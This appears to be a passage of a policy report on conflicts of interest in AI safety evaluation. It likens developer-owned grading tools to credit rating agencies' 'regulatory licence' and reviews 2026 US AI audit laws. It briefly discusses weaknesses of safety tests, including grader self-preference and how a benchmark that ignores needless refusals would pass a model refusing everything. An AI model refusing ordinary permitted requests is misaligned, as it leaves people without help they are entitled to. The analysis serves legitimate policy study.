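A developer may be mistaken about what it trained a model on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. A correction the same month said that the company had used a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test questions. The mistake did not affect the scores, which came from a separate set of questions that the model had not trained on. ARC-AGI-1 measures ability rather than safety, but the same mistake could easily happen with a safety test.

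Even if nobody trains on the tests, the maker's experience determines which tests exist. Developers mostly see their own models' failures, and they fix many of them. Suppose a developer's model and a rival's each have eight remaining weaknesses. The developer builds its tests from faults it has already found and fixed, so the tests cover none of its own model's eight. Three of the rival's eight resemble those old faults, so the tool finds three weaknesses in the rival's model and none in the developer's, although the two are equally weak. If the developer released the tests before fixing the faults, the tool would favour the rival instead.

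Users could correct this by adding their own tests, but the tool's suggestions are hard to ignore. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried Anthropic's test-building software on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before he had read the conversations, the software presented a menu of possible failures to choose from. He and a colleague took the recommended option, a test of the rules for transferring calls, because they thought a typical user would. They had no way to know whether call transfers were a real problem for that assistant. Husain argues that people should look at their own data first.

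### Where harm begins

Anthropic's guidance reduces a safety test to whether the model did "the right thing" given a specific input. Somebody has to define that, and a developer will naturally use the policy it wrote for its own models.

In one CAREBench case, someone asked GPT-5.4 how to find isolated children on a Minecraft server and gain their trust. The model refused, called the plan abusive, and then offered advice on running a server safely, such as keeping conversations public and not messaging children privately without a parent. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues present this as an example of the model's characteristic failure, a refusal followed by a harmful change of direction, because the advice had much the same structure as the original request. A developer that trains its models to offer safe alternatives would probably pass the answer. Neither view is dishonest, but a tool that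 applied the developer's view would have given GPT-5.4 a much better grade if many of its other failures were like this.

A test can also favour caution. CAREBench does not penalise needless refusals, and a model that refused all 500 requests would pass 99.9% of them. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues expect developers to test for needless refusals separately. Anthropic advises researchers who study users' wellbeing to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. A test that counts both will favour either a strict developer or a permissive one, depending on how much weight it gives each kind of failure.

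Graders disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), every AI judge rated fewer than 10% of requests about violence as safe. But all the judges except Gemma 3 rated most requests as safe in a category of misuse that was less explicitly harmful. A developer's policy therefore has the most influence on grading where harm is least obvious.

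The pass mark can change which of two models looks safer. CAREBench scores answers from 1 to 5 and fails anything at 1.7 or above. By that standard GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the time and Grok 4.1 failed 33%, so Grok looked much safer. But many of GPT-5.4's failures were mild. If only scores of 4 or more counted as failures, GPT-5.4 would fail about 10% of the time and Grok about 25%.

An analyst at OpenAI who saw these results could sincerely argue that a safety test should count only serious failures, while an analyst at xAI, which makes Grok, could argue that mild failures matter because they are so common. Each would probably find their own argument more convincing after seeing the scores. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the cutoff that best matched human judgments, a method that did not depend on whose model won. This method could not settle the matter completely, because two parents who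 judged the same answer agreed only 78% of the time.

### One tool, many deployers

A popular tool can also have blind spots that harm many deployers at once. Suppose 100 banks build agents on the same model, and the model has a fault that a typical tool catches 90% of the time. If each bank uses a different tool and the tools' errors are independent, about ten banks will miss the fault, but one of the others will probably report it to the developer. If all 100 use the same tool with the same settings, there is a 90% chance that every bank catches the fault and a 10% chance that none does. On average, ten banks still miss it, but sharing a tool makes it far more likely that the whole industry is exposed. An attacker who finds such a fault at one bank can then try it at the other 99.

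Using several graders helps less than their number suggests if they make similar mistakes. If k graders are equally noisy and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Five graders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. The formula covers only random noise. If every grader misses misinformation, as the HarmBench classifier often did, averaging them will not find it.

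A common tool also makes blind spots easier to fix, because users can report them to one place and one update can fix them for everybody. Promptfoo's large user base makes it more likely that somebody will notice a missing test. But people notice missing tests mostly when something goes wrong, and a hundred clean reports from the same tool can look like a hundred separate pieces of evidence that nothing will go wrong.

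### What disclosure of ownership reveals

If the bank's report states that OpenAI owns Promptfoo and also supplied the agent's model, a regulator knows that there is a conflict of interest and roughly which way it could bias the grade, but not whether the grade is biased or by how much. The regulator cannot correct for bias by subtracting a fixed number of points from every grade a developer's tool gives, because the size of self-preference varies between models and tasks, and some graders score models from their own family more harshly than they score other models.

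Ownership of the tool is also a poor guide to which model did the grading. The bank could use Promptfoo with a Claude grader, so that one OpenAI model wasn't grading another, but OpenAI would still have chosen the tests. If it used the UK government's Inspect with a GPT grader instead, the ownership statement would show no conflict, even though an OpenAI model was grading another OpenAI model.

Disclosing the grader model as well would reveal that relationship, though not a link through training data. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to report enough for readers to understand results and use them responsibly. *Declare and Justify* (2024) goes further, arguing that evaluators should state and defend the assumptions behind a test, for example that a model which fails an easier stand-in task could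 not manage the dangerous one by another route. For the bank, this would mean explaining why the tests cover the ways its agent is likely to fail, where its definition of harm came from, and whether it set the pass mark before seeing the results. The bank could answer the last question from its own records, but it might need OpenAI's help to answer the first, and OpenAI may not know what its tests miss.

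## Regulatory reliance: what changes when a rule accepts the grade

Someone who distrusts a safety grade can usually ignore it. But when a law attaches a benefit to a passing grade, whoever holds one gets the benefit even if nobody trusts the grade. This use of a private grade in a law or rule is regulatory reliance, and it gives the grade a legal value apart from the information it provides.

Bank capital rules are a simple example. Capital is shareholders' money that a bank must have to absorb losses. Before the 2008 crisis, US rules required capital worth 4% of ordinary mortgages but only 1.6% of mortgage securities rated AA or better, according to a history of the rating agencies from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre. On $100 million of securities, the rating cut the required capital by $2.4 million. If shareholders' money cost a bank ten percentage points a year more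 than borrowed money, the rating saved it $240,000 a year, even if the bank thought the rating was too generous.

### How ratings got into the rules

American bank supervisors began using ratings in 1930, as Partnoy (1999) recounts in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* An official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked out a way to reduce a bank's whole bond portfolio to a single number based on the bonds' ratings. In September 1931, with bond prices collapsing, the Comptroller of the Currency let national banks keep bonds rated BBB or better on their books at cost but required them to write down the rest.

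In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying speculative bonds, which he defined by reference to "recognized rating manuals". More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that the rating agencies' past records did not justify giving them this power. The Comptroller replied that he had no intention of delegating a bank's judgment to anyone. But issuers now wanted their bonds rated before sale, whereas the agencies had previously rated them only afterward.

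The next large step came in June 1975, when the SEC changed its net capital rule, Rule 15c3-1. The rule sets how much securities dealers must subtract from the market value of their holdings when calculating whether they have enough capital. The change made this subtraction, known as a haircut, smaller for highly rated bonds. A dealer could have exploited this by setting up a friendly rating agency to rate everything AAA, so the SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

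The SEC never defined the term. Its main test was whether the market already recognised an agency as credible, and that test is hard for a new agency to pass while its ratings have no legal use. The SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000.

Other rules soon used the same category. Money market funds could hold only securities with one of the two highest short-term ratings, and companies with investment-grade debt could register new bonds on a shorter form. By the end of the century, according to the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*, regulators had put ratings into hundreds of rules on securities, pensions, banking, property and insurance. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009 that regulators had given the agencies' judgments "the force of law".

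### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Partnoy, a law professor, tried to explain why rating agencies were more profitable than ever when he thought their ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s. His evidence was that agencies often downgraded a borrower only after the market had noticed its troubles.

Partnoy argues that credit rating agencies had begun to sell a second product, which he calls a regulatory licence. He illustrates it with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair Inc., that inspects meat. While buyers are free to ignore its grades, Upton has to be accurate or they stop paying. Then the government rules that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies, including Upton, may award the grade. Sellers now need Upton's stamp even if buyers have stopped trusting it, so Upton can approve meat bulked out with fat and filler as long as it keeps the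 government's approval.

The argument holds only if the rule imposes a real cost that a good grade removes. New graders must also find it hard to enter the market, because competition would otherwise drive the price of the licence down to the cost of issuing it. Finally, the regulator must be slow to punish bad grades, because close checks would replace the discipline that buyers used to provide. Partnoy accepts that agencies without a licence depend on their reputations. He recommended replacing ratings in the rules with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond.

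The main historical objection is that people relied on ratings before regulators did. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, searched American court records from 1900 to 1940 and found that citations of the agencies' manuals rose sharply in the 1920s. In a 1922 case about whether a trustee had invested prudently, the auditing judge looked up the bond in Moody's manual and quoted its rating of A. The Comptroller's 1931 instructions to his examiners did not explain what a rating was, presumably because the examiners already knew.

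This weakens the claim that the 1930s rules made the agencies important, though many of the court cases used the manuals for prices and company facts, not for ratings. It also partly supports Partnoy, because the legal value of a rating may be older than he thought. Flandreau and Sławatyniec argue that the courts had created a "legal license" of their own, since a trustee who bought highly rated bonds had a defence if the bonds failed.

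In *A hard nut to crack*, Mennillo and Sinclair question whether official recognition was the main barrier to competition among credit rating agencies. The number of recognised agencies eventually rose from three to ten, but the three largest kept more than 90% of the market. They think a market whose participants want one common judgment of credit risk will always settle on a few agencies.

### When checking stops paying

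Partnoy makes his argument without a formal model and doesn't say how large the legal benefit must be before it changes an agency's behaviour. Opp, Opp and Harris model this effect in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. They find that a rule favouring high ratings always produces more of them, but may make ratings more or less informative. If the legal benefit is large enough, gathering information is no longer profitable for the agency.

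A simplified example shows why. As in the earlier example of shopping for bond ratings, a project costs 100 to build, a good one is worth 120 and a bad one 60. A single agency can do either a thorough check, which costs 4 per project and is right 90% of the time, or a quick one, which costs 1 and is right 80%. The agency gives a high rating to every project that looks good, and only those projects go ahead.

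Buyers know which check the agency uses. They pay what a highly rated project is worth on average, plus y, the amount that a rule saves them if they hold something with a high rating. The agency has no competitors, so it can collect the whole surplus as fees. If a share g of projects are good and the check has accuracy a, the agency's profit per project is

g·a·(20 + y) − (1 − g)·(1 − a)·(40 − y) − cost of the check.

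Suppose 40% of projects are good and no rule favours high ratings, so y is 0. The agency earns 7.2 − 2.4 − 4 = 0.8 from a thorough check and 6.4 − 4.8 − 1 = 0.6 from a quick one, so it chooses the thorough check.

The agency collects y on every high rating, including the mistaken ones. The quick check gives a high rating to 44% of projects and the thorough check to 42%, because most projects are bad and the quick check lets more of them through. Each increase in y therefore adds slightly more to the profit from the quick check, which becomes the more profitable of the two when y passes 10.

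If 60% of projects are good, the same benefit makes the agency more careful. Most mistakes are now rejections of good projects, so the thorough check produces more high ratings than the quick one (58% against 56%). The agency starts with the quick check and switches to the thorough one when y passes 10.

The agency could also approve every project without checking any. If the benefit y were zero, this would lose money, because buyers know that the average project is worth less than it costs. But the agency collects y on every project this way, compared with only about half of them if it uses either check. If y is large enough, approving everything is the most profitable choice, whichever market the agency is in.

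| Regulatory benefit (y) | Agency's choice if 40% are good | Share rated high | Agency's choice if 60% are good | Share rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thorough check | 42% | Quick check | 56% |
| 20 | Quick check | 44% | Thorough check | 58% |
| 35 | No check | 100% | No check | 100% |

The agency stops checking when the legal benefit, y, reaches about 30 in the weaker market and 22 in the stronger one. At y = 35 in the weaker market, buyers knowingly pay 119 for projects worth 84 on average, with the other 35 paying for the legal benefit.

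The argument that reputation keeps graders honest fails here because it depends on someone exposing a lie, and the agency in this example hasn't deceived its buyers. They would learn nothing new from a scandal. The rule was meant to protect people such as a bank's depositors, who never see the ratings, and they are the ones who lose. The example assumes the rule stays fixed, but a regulator that noticed every project getting a high rating might change it.

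### Evidence that the licence has a price

Measuring the value of a regulatory licence requires a case in which a rating's legal status changes but the rating does not. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) uses one from February 2003, when the SEC recognised DBRS, a Canadian rating agency, and so allowed regulated investors to count its ratings towards legal requirements.

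Bond yields then moved in the direction of DBRS's ratings. A DBRS rating one step higher than the other agencies' was associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the company's borrowing cost, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated more favourably than its competitors did, as one would expect if investors were using whichever rating satisfied the rule. If recognition had merely persuaded investors to take DBRS more seriously, its low ratings should have raised yields as much as its high ones reduced them.

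*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) tested whether a valuable licence made ratings worse. It compared US corporate bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975 with those rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978. If standards had not changed, a Baa bond (Moody's equivalent of BBB) should have carried the same risk in both groups.

By the end of 1987, 2.18% of the earlier bonds had defaulted, and the default rate for the later bonds was 4.28 percentage points higher. The gap shrank somewhat after the researchers allowed for differences in rating, but it remained statistically significant. A slightly generous rating brings the largest legal benefit at Baa, the lowest investment grade. Among bonds that Moody's first rated Baa, the later ones were 19.5% more likely to fall to speculative grade (19% in the published version, *Did Government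 Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*).

The obvious alternative explanation is the issuer-pays model, which arrived in the same decade. Behr and colleagues therefore used only ratings from Moody's, which had charged issuers since 1970. They also repeated the test with false dates for the rule change and did not find similar results. Both groups went through the recession of 1981 and 1982.

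The study still has two weaknesses. The earlier group includes bonds that had already survived the recession of 1973 to 1974, while the later group consists of new issues, and ratings may not capture every difference between the two groups. The SEC also gave ratings more legal uses on the same day that it restricted who could supply them, so the study cannot show which change caused the damage.

Moody's had not stopped checking companies' credit quality, either. After 1975, a company rated Baa was 3.6 times as likely to default as one rated A, compared with 3.0 times before. Moody's kept companies in roughly the right order but gave higher ratings across the scale. The CDO ratings that Griffin and Tang studied were closer to the extreme case in Opp and colleagues' model, because deals of very different quality received similar amounts of AAA-rated debt.

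Who pays the grader may also affect how much harm a licence does. Behr and colleagues cite a study which found that the ratings of Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, did not get worse after the SEC recognised it. The study covers only one small agency, but it suggests that a licence does the most harm when the grader already has a reason to please the seller.

### Taking ratings out again

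After the crisis, Congress adopted Partnoy's remedy. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate.

Regulators replaced letter grades with less tidy tests. In 2012 the Comptroller redefined an "investment grade" bond for national banks as one whose issuer has an adequate capacity to repay, so that the risk of default is low. Each bank has to make that judgment and defend it to an examiner. The SEC let companies use its shorter registration form if they had sold at least $1 billion of debt in the previous three years. An examiner can check that figure in minutes, but it measures a company's size and experience rather than its risk.

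Much of the burden of such changes is hard to put in dollars. A large bank already employs credit analysts, while a small one may have bought ratings because it doesn't. Two banks can also now classify the same bond differently. State insurance supervisors, whom section 939A did not cover, replaced ratings on mortgage securities with loss estimates from Pimco and BlackRock. Insurers then needed less capital for those securities. Pimco and BlackRock are also large bond investors, so the new arrangement created its own conflict of interest.

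Regulators removed ratings from their rules slowly and incompletely. Mennillo and Sinclair report that the SEC was still working through its references to ratings several years after the Act, and that market representatives strongly opposed a plan to take ratings out of the international bank capital rules. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) concludes that the reforms failed and accuses regulators of thwarting Congress "at every turn".

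One episode shows how much bargaining power the rating agencies had gained. Dodd-Frank also made them liable as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its official sales documents, so they refused to let issuers do so. Sellers of asset-backed bonds then could not comply with another rule, which required those documents to disclose the ratings. In November 2010 the SEC gave way and said it would not act against sellers that left the ratings out.

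Private reliance on credit ratings has been even harder to remove, because repealing a regulation doesn't take ratings out of private contracts and policies. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, found ratings written into contracts, investment mandates and firms' internal limits. For instance, a pension fund may forbid its manager to buy anything rated below BBB, and a derivatives contract may require a company to post more collateral if its rating falls.

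Mennillo and Sinclair see this persistence as a problem for Partnoy's theory, because ratings that keep their users without legal backing must offer some other benefit. But they concede that decades of official use may have made using ratings a habit. A clean test would need a market where rules had never relied on ratings.

### What a bare pass would be worth in AI

AI safety grades are much closer to that starting point, although several governments have begun to attach legal consequences to outside assessments. The loophole that worried the SEC in 1975 already exists, because a bank can loosen a grading tool's instructions itself. If a law accepted a pass from any tool, companies would therefore have a reason to choose the easiest settings. Restricting the law to an approved list would give those on the list something like the position Moody's gained.

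The danger also depends on what the law gives in return for a pass. The value of a "bare pass", y in the earlier example, is what the holder would gain from passing even if the test were worthless.

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million a year from an AI agent, before any legal claims. Each year, the agent has a 5% chance of causing serious harm that leads to a $40 million claim, and the company would lose 80% of such cases. Its expected legal bill is 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 million = $1.6 million a year. We can use these invented numbers to rank five forms of reliance, which the table treats separately.

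| What the pass does | Value at a 5% risk | Value at a 15% risk | Who has reason to look behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits the company to sell the agent | $8.4m | $5.2m | The regulator |
| Shields the company from liability | $1.6m | $4.8m | Almost nobody, if the shield is complete |
| Qualifies it for a public contract worth a tenth of its sales | $0.8m | $0.5m | The buyer |
| Serves as evidence in court, cutting its chance of losing from 80% to 60% | $0.4m | $1.2m | The injured person's lawyers |
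| Earns a 10% discount on insurance priced at the expected legal bill | $0.2m | $0.5m | The insurer |

The company puts permission to sell first because it has no business without it. A regulator could reduce the value of a bare pass by treating the pass as the start of its review, or by offering another route to market, such as an assessment by its own staff.

A liability shield comes second, but it creates the worst incentives. It is worth most to the company with the most dangerous product, which also has the strongest reason to look for a lenient evaluator. In this example, the shield becomes more valuable than permission to sell once the risk of harm exceeds about 16%. If a law granted both benefits for the same passing grade, that grade would be worth the full $10 million however dangerous the agent was. A presumption that the injured person could rebut would be worth less, because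 that person might be able to show that the test was weak.

A procurement condition affects one buyer, and that buyer can ask for the underlying answers or run its own tests. It could still rank higher if most of a company's customers were public bodies, or if private buyers copied the government's checklist without having the staff to make those checks.

A grade that only counts as evidence in court gives less legal protection than one that rules out liability, because opposing lawyers can ask who chose the tests, how many runs there were and whether anyone overruled the grader. This scrutiny may weaken as judges get used to a grade, as American courts got used to Moody's manual in the 1920s.

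An insurance discount is the safest form of reliance, since an insurer that accepts a worthless pass will pay for the accidents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 for this reason, and by the 1920s the public trusted its label without any support from regulation. The American workplace safety regulator later named it one of two authorised testers for certain equipment, which gave its mark legal force. Partnoy does not show that the laboratory's testing got worse, which counts against any claim that a licence must make a grader worse. The regulator also opened the field to other laboratories, and ten had official recognition by 1993.

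A grade can move up this ranking without anyone deciding that it should. If a law required AI companies to carry insurance and every insurer insisted on a pass, the pass would in effect be a permit to sell. Insurers would still lose money on undeserved passes. But a fail could take a product off the market, which would worsen the conflict of interest for a developer that owned the tool and had supplied the model.

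The pressure on graders depends on both the size of the benefit and how it rises with the score. If a law gave the full benefit to an agent that scored 95% and none to one that scored 94%, that one point would be worth $8.4 million to the company in the example. The pressure would be greatest just below the cutoff, much as it was for bonds on the edge of investment grade. If the benefit instead rose evenly from 80% to 100%, the same point would be worth about $0.4 million.

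## What AI laws say about who may assess and who may pay

Under most AI rules that mention outside assessment, passing one has little legal value so far. California's rules are the most detailed. Two bills became law there on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a state designation for organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Illinois requires audits for the largest developers, while the White House has relied on promises.

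### Payment and proof under SB 813

California's *SB 813*, as enacted (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how a private body can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them.

The company under assessment may pay the independent verification organization (IVO) "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result of that assessment. This resembles the issuer-pays model for bond ratings, but without the success fee that was typical there.

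Even without success fees, an auditor that fails a client can lose next year's fee. Suppose it audits the client once a year and discounts future money at d = 0.9, as in the earlier reputation example. The client's later fees are then worth nine times this year's fee in total. If half of clients leave after a fail, each fail costs the auditor 4.5 fees on average. The ban on success fees removes an incentive worth one fee but not this larger one. The broader criterion that financial relationships must not affect an IVO's judgment might cover the larger incentive, depending on how the agency applies it.

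SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A company that does so can benefit if it is sued over harm from an AI system, because the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

An earlier version of SB 813 included a liability shield. Weil's July essay treats the bill as having failed, but lawmakers passed a changed version without the shield at the end of August. In the previous section's invented example, evidence in court was worth only a quarter as much to the company as a complete shield.

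Under the clause about lawsuits, the fact that an audit took place is relevant whatever its result, and the auditor need not be an IVO. A company could therefore cite an audit by a lenient firm, and the injured person's lawyers could cite one that was unfavorable to the company. A judge would presumably want to know what the audit found and who conducted it.

### The register of auditors

Under California's *AB 1405*, as enacted, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state (CalMatters, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A red-teaming exercise that only looks for bugs would probably not count.

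The independence rules changed a good deal on the way to the governor's desk.

| Issue | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned, along with job talks, only during the audit |
| Having worked for the audited company | No audit if it employed the auditor in the past 12 months | An individual can't work on the audit if, in the past 12 months, they had a job there with a material role in its subject |
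| Outside interests | No financial interest in the audited company, apart from the fee | No interest or relationship reasonably expected to impair independence or objectivity |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |

The enacted job rule is much weaker than the draft ban. An auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the audited company for a job a few days later. But the draft ban had drawbacks too. It needed an exception to California's general rule against restraints on taking new work, and it might have put people off auditing altogether in a field with few experts.

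The changes to the other rules matter more for developer-owned tools. The earlier draft might have allowed a developer to audit a competitor, because the developer has no financial interest *in* that competitor. It also had no specific rule against a company auditing a system it had built for the client. The enacted law directly covers auditors that built the system and probably covers those that compete with the client.

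The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This spares them from following two overlapping sets of rules. It also means that two auditors of the same company could be working under different rules.

Neither law does much to prevent rating shopping. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. IVOs must report their methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the Legislature each year, but not the grades they gave. A company with a bad report could therefore hire a second auditor and show people only the second report. Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years, so an investigator might still find the first report.

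### Arguments for and against the California bills

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (1 July 2026) contains the arguments on both sides. At that stage, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum set for complying with the law and an advanced set for companies that wanted to show they had done more.

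The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. It also liked that the commission could update technical standards without waiting for lawmakers to amend a statute. The Omidyar Network liked that the state would choose the goals and accredited experts would check whether AI systems met them. Some supporters had a commercial interest, such as BABL AI, an AI auditing firm that testified in favour of AB 1405. A state register could bring such firms more business.

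The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-person commission could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Lawmakers then dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The working groups partly answer the Chamber's objection, but also let developers help shape the criteria for their own assessors. As with open code, competitors are more likely to stop criteria that favour one developer than criteria that are too easy for everyone.

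TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that companies would face a patchwork of rules. It pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5), each with its own assumptions. This objection is weaker against the final version of SB 813, which does not require audits and directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. It would be stronger if several states each required a different audit.

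TechNet, the Chamber and two other trade groups had also opposed AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for audits and auditors. The committee saw this as a possible reason why earlier attempts to require audits had failed. Lawmakers had removed an annual audit requirement from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and cut similar requirements from other bills. A register with rules for auditors might therefore make a later mandate easier to pass. In July, two bills on companion chatbots (AB 2023 and SB 1119) already proposed annual audits.

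None of the arguments in the committee's analysis concerns who owns the auditors' tools.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. According to the California committee's analysis, the Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act.

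The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it and explain how the auditor manages them. The state's attorney general can read the report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

A clean audit in Illinois means that the developer followed the law and its own framework. It doesn't certify that a model is safe, since the framework may be undemanding. But an auditor has less room to favor the developer when checking whether it did what it promised than when judging how dangerous a model is.

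The Great American AI Act, a draft released by US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, came closest to giving AI assessors the legal position of rating agencies. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal centre would have licensed the IVOs, written their conflict-of-interest rules and revoked the licences of any that broke those rules.

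Compulsory demand and a restricted list of suppliers are two of the conditions in Partnoy's account of how rating agencies came to sell a regulatory licence. As a safeguard, the draft would have had the centre review the audits, and the centre could have noticed an IVO that passed everyone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years.

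In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from that draft. The bill includes independent audits and places heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Its prospects looked poor by autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of that month, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

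Some developers want a pass to have much more legal effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay, which the California committee quotes, that qualified third parties should have to test frontier models and that the government should block the release of those that fail. A pass would then be permission to sell, the most valuable form of reliance in the previous section's main example. This proposal could stop a dangerous release, but it would also put far more pressure on the tester than California's clause about lawsuits does.

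### Voluntary promises in Europe and Washington

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, binds only the developers that sign it. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. The developer finds and chooses the evaluator, and is exempt from this requirement in some cases, such as when it searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act, but a good result from an outside evaluator does not prove compliance by itself.

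The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. They promised to set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

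On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so stricter qualification rules might well bring it customers. Her objection still holds, because a developer that has to choose its own auditor within a month has a lot of freedom when independence is undefined.

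| Measure | Is assessment compulsory? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | What is a pass worth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | The company, at market rates | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| Illinois's Act | Yes, yearly, for the largest developers | The developer | The developer | Helps to show compliance with the Act |
| Great American AI Act (draft only) | Yes, twice a year, for large developers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Would have helped to show compliance |
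| EU code of practice | Only for developers that sign | The developer | Presumably the developer | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord | No | The developer | The developer | Nothing in law |

The five measures differ most in whether they require an assessment and what they offer in return. In all five, the company being assessed chooses its own assessor.

### Four cases under California's wording

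California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs and until 2029 to open the register, so the answers below are interpretations of the law's text. A court or the agency could interpret it differently.

AB 1405 mostly doesn't cover developers that audit their own models. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", which excludes a developer testing its own model for its own purposes and the bank that runs Promptfoo on its own agent. Both can keep testing their systems and publishing the results without following the independence rules. But if the developer registered as an auditor to assess other companies, the ban on evaluating its own work would stop it from issuing a registered audit of its own model.

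The ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit does not mention a third party. From 2029, the ban, taken literally, would stop a company's own staff from auditing its compliance, and they could not register because they aren't "auditors". Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, since the rest of the law treats the auditor and the audited company as different organisations. The agency could clarify this in its regulations.

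Suppose OpenAI offered to audit the bank's agent, which runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would be an auditor because it would be working for someone else. The ban on evaluating one's own work covers a system that the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated "for the auditee". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it built the model for everybody, and that the audit would cover only controls the bank had added, such as who can open which account. But the law gives such systems only as examples of an auditor's "own work", and OpenAI's model produces every answer the agent gives, so the ban might still apply.

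The rule on outside interests would be harder for OpenAI to avoid. It bars auditors with a business relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their objectivity. The law exempts reasonable pay for the audit itself but not the money OpenAI earns by selling the bank its model, so OpenAI probably could not do this audit.

SB 813's independence criteria are poorly suited to a developer auditing a rival, because they mainly concern whether the auditor depends on or is controlled by the company under assessment. A competitor would meet them easily, since it is not evaluating its own work and may have no business relationship with the rival. AB 1405 also rules out any "other interest" that could be expected to impair objectivity, and an interest in seeing the rival fail seems to qualify. The agency would have to decide whether competition alone is enough. The rival has some protection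 because it chooses its auditor and is unlikely to choose a competitor.

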